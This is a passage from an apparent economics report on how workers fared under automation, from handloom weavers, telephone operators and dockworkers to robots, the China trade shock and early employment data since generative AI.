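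Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson reached a much more optimistic conclusion in 1983, calculating that manual workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein replied in 1998 with new figures for earnings and the cost of living, and found a rise of less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. The dispute is over whether most workers shared in the gains from industry within a generation of the first power looms, or whether many died before the gains arrived.

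The answer also depends on which workers one counts. In Allen's figures for Lancashire, the real pay of building labourers rose steadily from about 1770, that of farm labourers changed little, and that of handloom weavers rose sharply and then collapsed. An average across these groups depends on how much weight each one gets, and a weaver could not judge his own prospects from it.

Allen suggests that Acemoglu and Restrepo's model could explain the pause. In the model, machines first reduce the demand for workers and hold down their pay, and low pay then makes it more profitable to invent new tasks for people to do. This fits the order of events, but the population was also growing fast and the long wars with France had disrupted trade and prices, so stagnant wages alone are not evidence that machines caused the stagnation.

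### Telephone operators

In 1920, operators connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 of them, nearly all women. Automatic switches had existed since the 1890s, but AT&T, which ran most of the network, began recommending them to its regional companies only in 1917. The share of its telephones with dials reached 32 percent by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last exchanges became automatic in 1978.

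Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, notes that operators kept their jobs for decades after the technology to replace them arrived. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to how much of AT&T's business had grown up around its operators. The company had to adapt its other activities to the new equipment, which at first paid for itself only in large markets. Employment also grew because the number of calls was growing. *Telephone Operators*, an entry in the engineering history encyclopaedia ETHW, puts AT&T's peak at more than 350,000 operators in the late 1940s.

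The change was abrupt for the operators in any one town. A company needed two or three years to prepare an exchange, but then moved the wires to the new equipment in a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get them until March 1939.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences in timing to estimate the effects of automation. They collected the dates from company archives and thousands of local newspaper articles, and compared 261 smaller cities that changed over by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not. Employment had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, which makes the comparison more credible.

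To find out what happened to the operators themselves, the researchers had to trace women who often changed their names on marriage. They used family trees that genealogists had posted online to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. Where possible, they compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from her neighbourhood.

Automation reduced a telephone operator's chance of still doing the job ten years later by about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third. Many young women would have left anyway, which limited the effect. Operators over 25, for whom the job was more likely to be a career, were about 7 points less likely to be in paid work of any kind. Operators of any age who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those of comparable operators in cities without dial telephones. Older operators also became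 more likely to move away.

An official survey published in 1933 covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, as shop assistants, clerks, switchboard operators for private firms, factory hands and waitresses. The other 27 had done neither. Many of those who found work had been unemployed in the meantime and now earned less.

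Young women who reached working age after the change fared better. The number of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent in the cities that automated. As many as 40 percent of operators left each year, so 100 posts could have employed 400 different women over a decade. Far more people therefore lost a chance at the job than lost a job they already had. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of young women at work. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid about as well, or restaurant jobs, which paid less. The youngest were the most likely to work in restaurants.

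Much of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. They found little support for other explanations. For example, telephone charges tended to rise after automation, so cheaper calls cannot have created the jobs.

The best estimate is that young women's employment rose by 0.03 percentage points, but the margin of error is wide. Even a lenient statistical test does not quite rule out that each lost operator's job left one more young woman out of work. The wage data are weaker still and are consistent with a rise or fall of 10 percent. Young women's employment did fall after automation in manufacturing cities and in those the Great Depression hit hardest, so new work for them depended on whether employers wanted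 to hire.

The United States had no national system of unemployment insurance until 1935, so the operators had little support beyond what their employers offered. Telephone companies rehired some of the women and asked local businesses to hire others.

### Dockworkers

West Coast dockworkers reached a deal with employers on mechanization before most of the machines arrived. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won rules that limited the size of loads, fixed the number of workers in a gang and sometimes made employers pay for handling the same cargo twice. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history of San Francisco's docks, the union's leader Harry Bridges and his colleagues concluded that they could not resist new technology indefinitely, so they decided to sell the rules while employers would still pay for them.

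The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out the employers' side of the bargain. Employers promised to add $5 million a year for five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund would guarantee dockworkers pay for a certain number of hours a week, even if machines left them with less work, and would provide other benefits. Employers and the union could also jointly require men to retire early, so the workforce could shrink without layoffs.

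In return, the union let employers change their methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need. If the two sides could not agree on how many workers a new method required, the employer could use his own number until an arbitrator decided. The agreement set a basic gang of nine, including a gang boss where the port used one. Loading by hand required four more, so a machine that did the lifting could cut the gang from thirteen to nine. But employers could not make individual men work dangerously hard.

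The guarantee had gaps. It covered hours lost to the new methods but not to a fall in trade, and if the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. It also applied only to men who were already fully registered ("A" men). According to the encyclopaedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, partly registered "B" men could not claim from the fund, although they kept the welfare and holiday benefits in the union's ordinary contract. The agreement offered nothing to people who might have joined the trade later.

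The bargain seems to have worked well for the men it covered. FoundSF reports that they gained job security, higher wages and better pensions, and that the industry saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. If that figure is right, employers paid out roughly a seventh of what they saved. The agreement also opened the way for shipping containers. The Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck* reports that containers greatly increased productivity and eliminated thousands of union jobs, while dockworkers' wages rose dramatically. Since the agreement protected established members, much of the loss probably fell on "B" men and people the ports never hired.

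The dockworkers received more than the weavers or the operators largely because they could delay the introduction of machines. A weaver working at home could not stop a manufacturer from opening a factory. Some telephone operators had independent unions, but company-run unions replaced them in the early 1920s, before most exchanges switched to automatic equipment.

### How fast the jobs disappeared

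The figures for weavers and operators allow a rough comparison of how quickly the jobs disappeared. Each rate below is the average share of the remaining jobs lost per year.

| Workers | Period | Jobs lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 1820–1835 | 1.6% |
| Handloom weavers | 1835–1845 | 10.8% |
| Telephone company operators, all | 1930–1940 | 1.7% |
| Telephone company operators, young white American-born women | 1930–1940 | 8.9% |
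| West Coast dockworkers | After 1960 | No annual figure |

In an occupation where people work for 40 years, about 2.5 percent retire each year. A loss of 1.6 percent a year therefore need not force anyone out, though it closes the trade to some newcomers. A loss of 10.8 percent a year forces many people to leave in mid-career or live on very little.

Operators left so often that attrition alone could have accounted for a national loss of even 8.9 percent of jobs a year. But the national figure is an average of towns where nothing changed and towns where most of the jobs vanished on one day. At 40 percent annual turnover, a company that stopped hiring three years before that day would have had only about a fifth of its operators left when it came, and it needed a fully staffed switchboard until then.

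These rates can't be compared with those in Levy Yeyati's model, which are shares of a country's whole workforce. By Allen's account, about one British man in ten wove cotton in the early nineteenth century. Even in the decade after 1835, the handloom trade therefore lost jobs equal to at most about half a percent of the country's men each year. Displacement on Levy Yeyati's slower path peaks at 2.6 percent of all workers a year. Other trades were also losing work to machines, but none of these three groups experienced anything close to an economy-wide change at that speed.

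### What the cases can say about AI

The experiences of the weavers and operators are good reason to treat people already in a job separately from those who might enter it later. New work can appear soon enough for a school leaver but too late for a woman of 40 who has spent half her life at a switchboard. The weavers' pay also collapsed before their jobs disappeared, so waiting for job losses to show up in the statistics can mean acting too late.

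It is much harder to make a forecast from these cases. In an article published in early 2024, Feigenbaum and Gross argue that their findings are, if anything, reassuring, because operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers now at risk will. This assumes that future job losses will be more gradual. An AI system can reach many employers over the internet without anyone rewiring an exchange, which could make the losses faster. But AT&T took most of a century to automate a single well-defined task, and firms today may find it just as hard to fit AI into the rest of their work.

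A more important difference may be where displaced workers can go. A young woman who could no longer become an operator could become a typist, because dial telephones did not replace typists. If AI systems take over several kinds of office work at once, the similar jobs that displaced workers would turn to may be shrinking too. In that case, what happened to the operators is a poor guide, except perhaps in the cities where the Depression had already made other jobs scarce.

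People remember trades that a machine wiped out and tend to forget those in which it took over a few tasks and the workers stayed, which makes automation look more destructive than it usually is. The dock agreement is also a poor guide to what a typical workforce can expect, because it is famous partly for how well it did for its members.

Other cases are missing from this list because the workers left less of a mark on the historical record. Before the weavers, spinning machines displaced the women who spun yarn by hand in cottages across England. Allen writes that the wool industry employed most of the country's women by 1770, so this loss was probably larger than the weavers'. He calls it the first large-scale technological unemployment. Families that had relied on a wife's spinning had to live on a farm labourer's wage. Followers of the economist Thomas Malthus blamed these families'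 poverty on having too many children.

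## Statistical studies of robots, import competition and lost jobs

Feigenbaum and Gross could measure how dial telephones affected operators because a town either had the new exchange or did not. Industrial robots spread through factories gradually, and the factories that buy them are often changing in other ways. If a factory buys robots because its sales are growing, robots and jobs will increase together even if each robot replaces several people. If it buys them because cheap imports threaten its business, researchers may mistakenly blame the robots for job losses that the imports caused. Much of the work in these studies goes into ruling out such explanations.

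### Robots in American local labour markets

The best-known estimate for the United States comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*. They used 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and calculated how exposed each zone was to robots between 1990 and 2007:

exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (the industry's share of the zone's jobs at the start) × (the national increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

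Suppose carmakers across the country add ten robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. A zone where 20 percent of workers make cars then has an exposure of two robots per thousand workers, and a zone where 5 percent do has an exposure of 0.5. The measure leaves out what local factories bought, so one struggling plant's decision to automate cannot distort it.

A whole American industry might still have bought robots because it was in trouble. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in other advanced economies to predict their spread in the United States. If carmakers in several countries adopted robots at about the same time, they most likely did so because robots had improved.

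American firms added about one robot per thousand workers over the period. MIT Sloan reports that this reduced the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent in a zone with average exposure, compared with a zone with no exposure. If 65 percent of people have jobs, a place with 1,000 workers has about 1,540 people, and 0.39 percent of them is about six. Each extra robot was therefore associated with about six fewer jobs in the area. Some of those jobs may have been in shops and other local businesses that lost customers.

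Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in an earlier version of *Robots and Jobs*, report that the zones that later received the most robots had not been on a different path from other zones between 1970 and 1990. Their results also held when they accounted for imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and the decline of routine jobs, and did not depend on the car industry, which had more robots per worker than any other.

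Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge two remaining weaknesses. Using data on other countries' robots does not help if the same pressure, such as rising wages or new foreign competition, led an industry to automate in both Europe and the United States. Industries that buy robots may also buy other labour-saving technology, in which case the six lost jobs are the combined effect of both. A third weakness is that the method only compares places with one another, so the estimated loss for the whole country, which is about half as large, depends on further assumptions.

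The earlier version also found no group of workers, by occupation or education, whose employment rose enough to offset the losses. If robots generally had this effect, other countries should show the same pattern.

### Germany, where the young adjusted

German manufacturers also lost jobs to robots. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018) put the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot and found that growth in service jobs offset it exactly. The whole decline in manufacturing jobs came from factories hiring fewer new people, not from robots pushing out existing workers.

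*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that employment became more stable for people already working in industries exposed to robots, because many of them took over new tasks at the same plant. The new tasks made their jobs better by several measures. Young people also became more likely to choose college or university over vocational training.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *German Robots*, reported worse results for pay. Workers who kept their jobs accepted lower wages to do so. The losses fell mainly on machine operators with mid-level skills, while highly skilled managers gained. Productivity rose, but average wages did not.

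The 2018 presentation mentions retraining within firms and the legal cost of dismissing people as part of the explanation. If so, robots had a milder effect in Germany partly because employers had reasons to find their workers other work. The harm shifted to school leavers who would once have joined a factory. Telephone automation in the United States had roughly the opposite effect, because existing operators bore most of the harm while young women found other work.

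### Companies that grow while their rivals shrink

Companies that install robots usually go on to employ more people, but this doesn't show that robots create jobs overall. In France, 598 of 55,390 manufacturing firms bought robots between 2010 and 2015, and total hours worked at those firms rose by 10.9 percent. However, according to the robotics news site Robohub, each increase of 20 percentage points in robot use reduced employment in the industry as a whole by 3.2 percent. The firms with robots were taking customers from firms without them.

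In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) found the same in the Netherlands. From 2009 to 2020, only 218 of nearly 47,000 industrial firms adopted robots. Compared with similar firms, the adopters increased output by about 15 percent and hours worked by about 4 percent. At firms without robots, a one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' robot use reduced hours by 6 percent. A worker can therefore lose a job because a competitor across the country installed a robot, and a survey of only the firms that automate would miss that loss.

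The Dutch records also show that after a firm adopted robots, hourly pay was 5.4 percent lower for manual workers in routine jobs and 3.4 percent higher for everyone else. These figures mix changes in people's pay with differences in whom the firms employed. When the researchers followed the same individuals over time, the loss shrank to about 1 percent and the gain to 1.5 percent. The data covered too few years to show long-term effects.

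Other studies have reached different conclusions about the least skilled workers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work on France by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, who found that investment in equipment increased jobs even for unskilled production workers. They also cite work on Finland that found no harm to low-skilled workers from advanced machinery. Both used broad measures that include machines that don't automate any work, which may explain why their results differ.

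Companies that automate tend to be growing already. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found in *Firm-Level Automation* that Dutch firms that automated added jobs faster than other firms, but that their job growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. Comparing them with firms that never automate therefore makes automation look better for workers than it is.

### Workers whose employers automate

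To avoid that comparison, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, compared workers at firms that automated in different years. They used annual records of what Dutch companies paid outside specialists for automation, from self-service checkouts to warehouse systems. Spending usually came in bursts. In 10,422 of 35,567 firms, there was at least one year when automation took at least three times its normal share of the firm's costs.

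The researchers then followed people who had been with the firm for at least three years, and matched them with workers in the same sector and on similar pay whose employers invested heavily in automation at another time. Workers at the automating firms lost about 1 percent of a year's pay in the year of the investment, and the loss grew to 3 percent in the fifth year.

For someone earning €40,000, the loss is €400 in the first year, then €600, €800, €1,000 and €1,200, or €4,000 in all. Benefits, almost entirely unemployment insurance, replaced about €600 of that, or 15 percent, even though the Dutch scheme at the time was generous, paying eligible workers for up to 38 months. In the final published version, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) put the total loss at 9 percent of a year's earnings instead of 10.

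These figures are averages for all workers with three years at the firm, including the many who stayed and lost nothing. If the whole loss fell on one worker in ten, each would lose €40,000, a full year's pay. By the fifth year, automating firms were losing 12.5 percent of their remaining long-standing workers a year, compared with 8.8 percent at other firms. Early retirement was also about 18 percent more common, though still rare.

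Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the loss to time out of work, since they found no strong evidence that daily pay fell. But the extra time out of work was only about 13 days over five years, less than 4 percent of one year. A fall in daily pay too small to detect in the data may also have contributed.

Older workers and those at small firms lost more than average, while people hired within the previous three years had no measurable losses. Spending on computers, unlike spending on automation, did not reduce workers' earnings. *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023) points out that automation works more gradually than mass layoffs and displaces far fewer people.

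The study stops after five years, but workers in declining occupations can fall behind for much longer. The economist Guido Matias Cortes found that the wages of workers in routine occupations had fallen by 16 percent by 2007 relative to similar workers' wages. On a salary of $45,000, that would be $7,200 a year. Wages grew faster for people who left routine work than for those who stayed. Part of that may be because the most capable people found it easiest to leave, so those who stayed would not necessarily all have gained by moving. Models such as Lehr and Restrepo's rely on evidence of this kind.

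*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, a Swedish study, estimates a smaller loss. Workers in declining occupations lost 2 to 5 percent of average earnings between 1986 and 2013, or seven to seventeen months' pay over the 28 years. Those who started near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale lost considerably more.

### Losing a job for any reason

Economists know more about job loss in general than about job loss from automation, because mass layoffs are easy to find in payroll records. They usually compare long-standing employees who lost their jobs in a mass layoff with similar people who kept theirs. The layoff has to be large, often at least 30 percent of the firm's workforce, so that the people who leave are not mostly those the employer wanted to get rid of.

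Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published the founding study of this kind in 1993. It found that workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs still earned less in the long run, as Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) recount in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter later found that these losses are larger when people lose their jobs in a recession, and a wave of automation could have a similar effect if it put many people out of work at once. But mass layoffs are a poor guide to how gradual automation affects workers. In the Netherlands, mass layoffs also do lasting damage to wages, whereas Bessen and colleagues found no such damage among workers at automating firms.

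Technology can reduce what workers earn after losing a job, even if it did not cause the job loss. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used online job advertisements to measure how much employers in each occupation increased their demand for computer and software skills between 2007 and 2017, and combined this with US survey data on displaced workers' earnings before and after they lost their jobs.

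An office worker might lose her job because her employer goes bankrupt for reasons unrelated to computers. When she applies for the same job elsewhere, she may find that it now requires software she has never used, so she takes a job that still suits her skills but pays less. Braxton and Taska confirm in their summary that the pattern comes from people leaving the occupations whose requirements had changed most. If her pay falls by $10,000 and she is typical, about $4,500 of that is due to technological change.

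This means that counting only the people whom machines replaced leaves out much of the harm, although it doesn't mean that technology caused 45 percent of layoffs. It also gives some reason to expect that retraining could help, since a lack of particular skills is easier to fix than a lack of jobs.

### Imports from China as a fast shock

The best-measured example of rapid job loss across a whole country is the one caused by growing imports from China. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 percent in 1991 to 17.6 percent in 2015. Its share of the American market levelled off around 2010, but manufacturing employment in the places that competed with Chinese goods kept falling until at least 2019. According to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025), Chinese competition eliminated between 1.5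 and 2 million American manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007, about a quarter of the total decline. Those jobs were a small part of national employment, but the losses were concentrated in towns that made furniture, textiles and similar goods.

Acemoglu and Restrepo based their method for studying robots partly on research into Chinese import competition. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) calculated each area's exposure to Chinese imports from its initial mix of industries. They used Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growing strength as an exporter from problems specific to the United States.

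In their 2021 study, Autor and colleagues found that by 2019 Chinese competition had reduced manufacturing employment by the equivalent of 1.54 percent of the working-age population, and that 86 percent of this loss appeared as a fall in the share of people with any job. Economists had expected displaced factory workers to move to other industries or towns.

Incomes suffered as well. Autor and colleagues compared an area more exposed than three quarters of the country with one more exposed than only a quarter. From 2000 to 2019, income per person grew about 1.8 percentage points less in the more exposed area, though the estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical certainty. The gap had been about 2.4 points in 2015. Government payments grew about 2.7 points more. (The study prints 1.81, but its own coefficient of 4.03 gives 2.66.)

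Government payments are a small part of most people's income, so even a faster rise in them replaces little of the income lost. Suppose income per person would otherwise have been $50,000, including $8,000 from the government. In the more exposed area, total income is about $880 lower even though government payments are about $210 higher. Without the extra payments, the gap would have been about $1,090, so they offset roughly a fifth of the loss.

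Most of the extra money came through Social Security (public pensions and disability benefits) and Medicare (health care for older and disabled people). To receive either, a person generally had to retire or qualify as medically unable to work. Spending on programmes for low-income households hardly changed. The United States therefore supported displaced factory workers mainly by making it easier for them to stop working, and did little to help them find new jobs.

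Where people lived made a great difference. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the areas most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age people in North Hickory had a manufacturing job and only 15.6 percent had a degree. In Raleigh-Cary, the figures were 17 percent and 34.2 percent. Across the country, areas like these adjusted in quite different ways:

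| Effect by 2019 of a one-point rise in the share of the market taken by Chinese imports | Areas with fewer graduates | Areas with more graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in manufacturing jobs | Down 1.7 points | Down somewhat less |
| Share of people in any job | Down 2.5 points | Up, though imprecisely measured |
| Working-age population | No clear change | Down 9.1 percent |
| Income per person | Still lower | Back to normal from about 2016 |

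In areas with more graduates, people left and the employment rate of those who remained recovered. In areas with fewer graduates, people stayed, and other local businesses lost jobs along with the factories. Autor and colleagues suggest that falling house prices may have kept some people from moving, because owners found it harder to sell and renters had less reason to leave.

### Places recovered, but the workers mostly did not

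By 2013, new jobs in the exposed areas had made up for the lost manufacturing jobs, and from then on employment there grew faster than elsewhere. Judged only by the number of jobs, these places seemed to have adjusted after about a decade.

In a 2025 essay, Autor, Dorn and Hanson used Census Bureau records to follow individual workers and found that few of the original factory workers had moved into the new jobs. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with slower growth in pay, and they became less likely than similar workers elsewhere to move away. The new jobs, mainly in shops, health care, schools and restaurants, went to young adults and immigrants, and women accounted for more than three quarters of the net increase in employment. About two thirds of the growth was in jobs in the bottom third of the national pay range.

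A sharp fall in the number of young people entering manufacturing accounted for 56 percent of its decline, so reduced hiring was a major factor in the United States, as it was in Germany. The population grew faster than the number of jobs, and the share of people in work remained low. In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) describe the original workers as ageing in place while their communities changed.

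Among those workers, people who had started in the top third of the pay range had essentially caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019. Those in the bottom third were much less likely to be employed, and many in the middle third had dropped to lower pay.

### Whether the speed was to blame

Levy Yeyati's model separates the speed of a change from its size, but none of these studies can. To do that, researchers would need two similar places that lost the same number of jobs, one quickly and one slowly. Autor and colleagues argue that the speed of China's rise made things worse, because whole towns went into recession together and displaced workers had few local employers to turn to.

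The decline of American coal mining suggests that a slower pace of job loss would not necessarily have solved the problem. The number of mining jobs fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000, or about 5.5 percent of the remaining jobs a year. Yet in 2006 the most affected areas still had lower employment than they would have had without the decline. Autor and colleagues found little sign that people left these areas until about 25 years after the decline began. Two decades may be too short for such areas to adjust, or a town that depends on one industry may struggle however slowly the jobs disappear.

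Import competition is also an imperfect proxy for automation. A factory that cannot compete with Chinese furniture may close and lay everyone off, but one that buys robots usually survives, keeps some of its staff and may expand. The China shock is therefore better evidence about how displaced people and places cope than about how many people automation will displace. Industrial robots do physical work in factories, so the number of jobs lost per robot is no basis for predicting the effects of generative AI.

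### National totals and lower prices

A comparison between two places cannot detect anything that affects both equally. Suppose employment in a town with many robots falls by one percentage point relative to a town with none. The first town may have lost a point while the second lost nothing. The result would be the same if robots had made the whole country richer and employment had risen by one point in the first town and two in the second.

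To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to add a model of trade between areas. Cheaper cars from Michigan leave people in Texas with more to spend, which supports jobs in places with no robots. With this effect included, one more robot per thousand workers reduces the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* translates this into 3.3 jobs lost per robot. In the 2017 version, the national loss ranged from 3 to 5.6 jobs per robot depending on the assumptions, and the low figure counted only the losses in the industries that used the most robots.

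Critics of the research on China make a similar point. *The “China Shock” Demystified*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a full accounting supports a more optimistic view than the academic papers alone. Autor and colleagues largely agree about the net national effect. They cite models in which trade with China made the United States as a whole slightly better off, and they write that few economists would take their findings as a case for protectionism.

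They disagree that lower prices made up for the damage everywhere. Even when they used high estimates of how much Chinese imports had reduced consumer prices, they found that average real incomes had fallen in a substantial number of areas. The models that produce the small national gain also predict differences between areas only about a quarter as large as those in the data. Cheaper furniture helps nearly every household in the country a little, including those in North Hickory, but the savings are very unlikely to make up for a lost factory wage.

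## Employment data since generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images and computer code on request. Most people first came across it after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Unlike industrial robots, it mainly does office work, so it might displace clerks, programmers, designers and customer service staff.

The broadest figures show no sudden wave of job losses. According to the trade publication HRD America, US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But employers were hiring very little. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

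Unemployment can stay low while a technology harms some groups. The unemployment rate includes only people who have no job and are looking for one. It leaves out a graduate who stays at university because employers aren't recruiting, and another who trained as an analyst but works in a café. The US labour force has about 170 million people, so 170,000 would have to lose their jobs and stay unemployed to raise the rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

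### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at Goldman Sachs, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Even if all the workers laid off were American and still out of work, they would add only about 0.12 percentage points to the US unemployment rate.

The count includes a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. It misses hiring freezes, dropped vacancies and teams that shrink through attrition. In June 2026, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI, more than twice the monthly average of layoffs in the count.

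But some of the layoffs in the count may have little to do with automation. A company that hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, doubts that automation explains the layoffs, because evidence of productivity gains is scarce. He cites a report by the analytics company ActivTrak, which found that employees who use AI work 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. This finding is weak evidence against displacement, since busy people may be more likely to take up AI, and a firm can cut staff by having fewer people work longer.

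Companies can also lay people off to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April 2026 that the money for these jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was doing the work. A firm that dismisses 500 people to finance a data centre can truthfully name AI as the reason, but no machine has taken over their work, which is what economists usually mean by displacement.

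Challenger's monthly count of AI job cuts depends heavily on the reasons employers choose to give. Employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. That thirtyfold drop is too large to reflect a change in AI's ability to replace workers. By October, employers had attributed more of the year's cuts to market and economic conditions than to AI.

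Goldman also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because the construction figure estimates extra employment, while the layoff figure leaves out hiring that did not happen. The construction work also ends when the data centres are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers will become electricians before then.

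People who do lose jobs to AI seem to have trouble finding new ones. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, workers displaced from exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, and those aged 35 and over fare worst. Older telephone operators had the same disadvantage when their exchanges became automatic.

### The missing white-collar jobs

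In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a research organisation, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated missing hiring in American white-collar work by comparing actual employment with its 2005–2019 trend. If that trend had continued, there would have been about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There were about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

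White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Had white-collar employment followed its earlier trend, it would have grown by 800,000 over the same period, so it is now about 1.5 million jobs below that trend.

This part of the estimate is sensitive to the trend line. If trend growth since 2019 had actually been a quarter of a percentage point a year lower, the expected number of jobs would be about 580,000 lower, and the shortfall would shrink by more than a third. An ageing population could easily slow growth by that much.

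The timing also suggests that AI did not cause the whole shortfall. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), a summary from February, dates the job losses in finance, insurance, information and business services to late 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared, and attributes them to a mixture of pandemic over-hiring, streamlining and automation. AI may have prolonged this decline, but something else must have started it. In the November study, the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

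They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of vacancies was 3 to 8 percent lower in the year to June 2026 than its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. The difference is small, but it is a more specific sign of AI's effect, because neither interest rates nor over-hiring obviously explains why it appears mainly in those industries.

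According to ThePrint, the researchers Cline and Kaymak found that the share of unemployed American graduates aged 22 to 27 who find a job each month has been falling steadily since about 2000. Researchers whose data begin in 2022 could easily mistake the continuation of this decline for an effect of AI.

### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for displacement because chatbots can do much of their staff's work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The fall ended more than a decade of growth, began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

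That is a loss of about 2 percent of jobs a year, slow enough that employers could have managed it through attrition alone. Handloom weaving declined at a similarly slow rate from 1820 to 1835, then collapsed. The call-centre figures don't show whether call-centre employment will do the same.

In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Some of these jobs are also exposed to AI, so these workers could be displaced again.

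The Philippines, one of the world's main suppliers of call-centre services, is an exception so far. Its industry association says that contact centres and similar businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Cheaper labour may have attracted work from richer countries even as the worldwide total fell. If so, some American workers may have lost their jobs to Filipino workers rather than chatbots, and Filipino workers may keep their jobs only for longer, because replacing them saves less money.

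### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's monthly records from January 2021 to June 2026 for firms that were customers throughout that period. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees.

The researchers used ratings of the tasks in O*NET, the database that describes the claims clerk's job, to rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and divided them into five groups. Overall employment at the firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, which gives no sign of displacement across the economy.

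Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of other young workers. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

Growth in the less exposed groups nearly made up for the loss. Of every 100 workers in this age group in 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 were in the others. By June 2026, the 57 had fallen to about 51 and the 43 had risen to about 47, for a total of 98. But employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11 percent over the same period.

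Employers made the change by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more workers. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. German factories reduced their workforces in much the same way when they installed robots.

The study also compares occupations by how people use AI, using data that the AI company Anthropic publishes on conversations with its model Claude. The data classify conversations by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand tasks over. A one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use was associated with an 8 to 10 percent fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25, and the association weakened with age. In occupations where people work with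 the model, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

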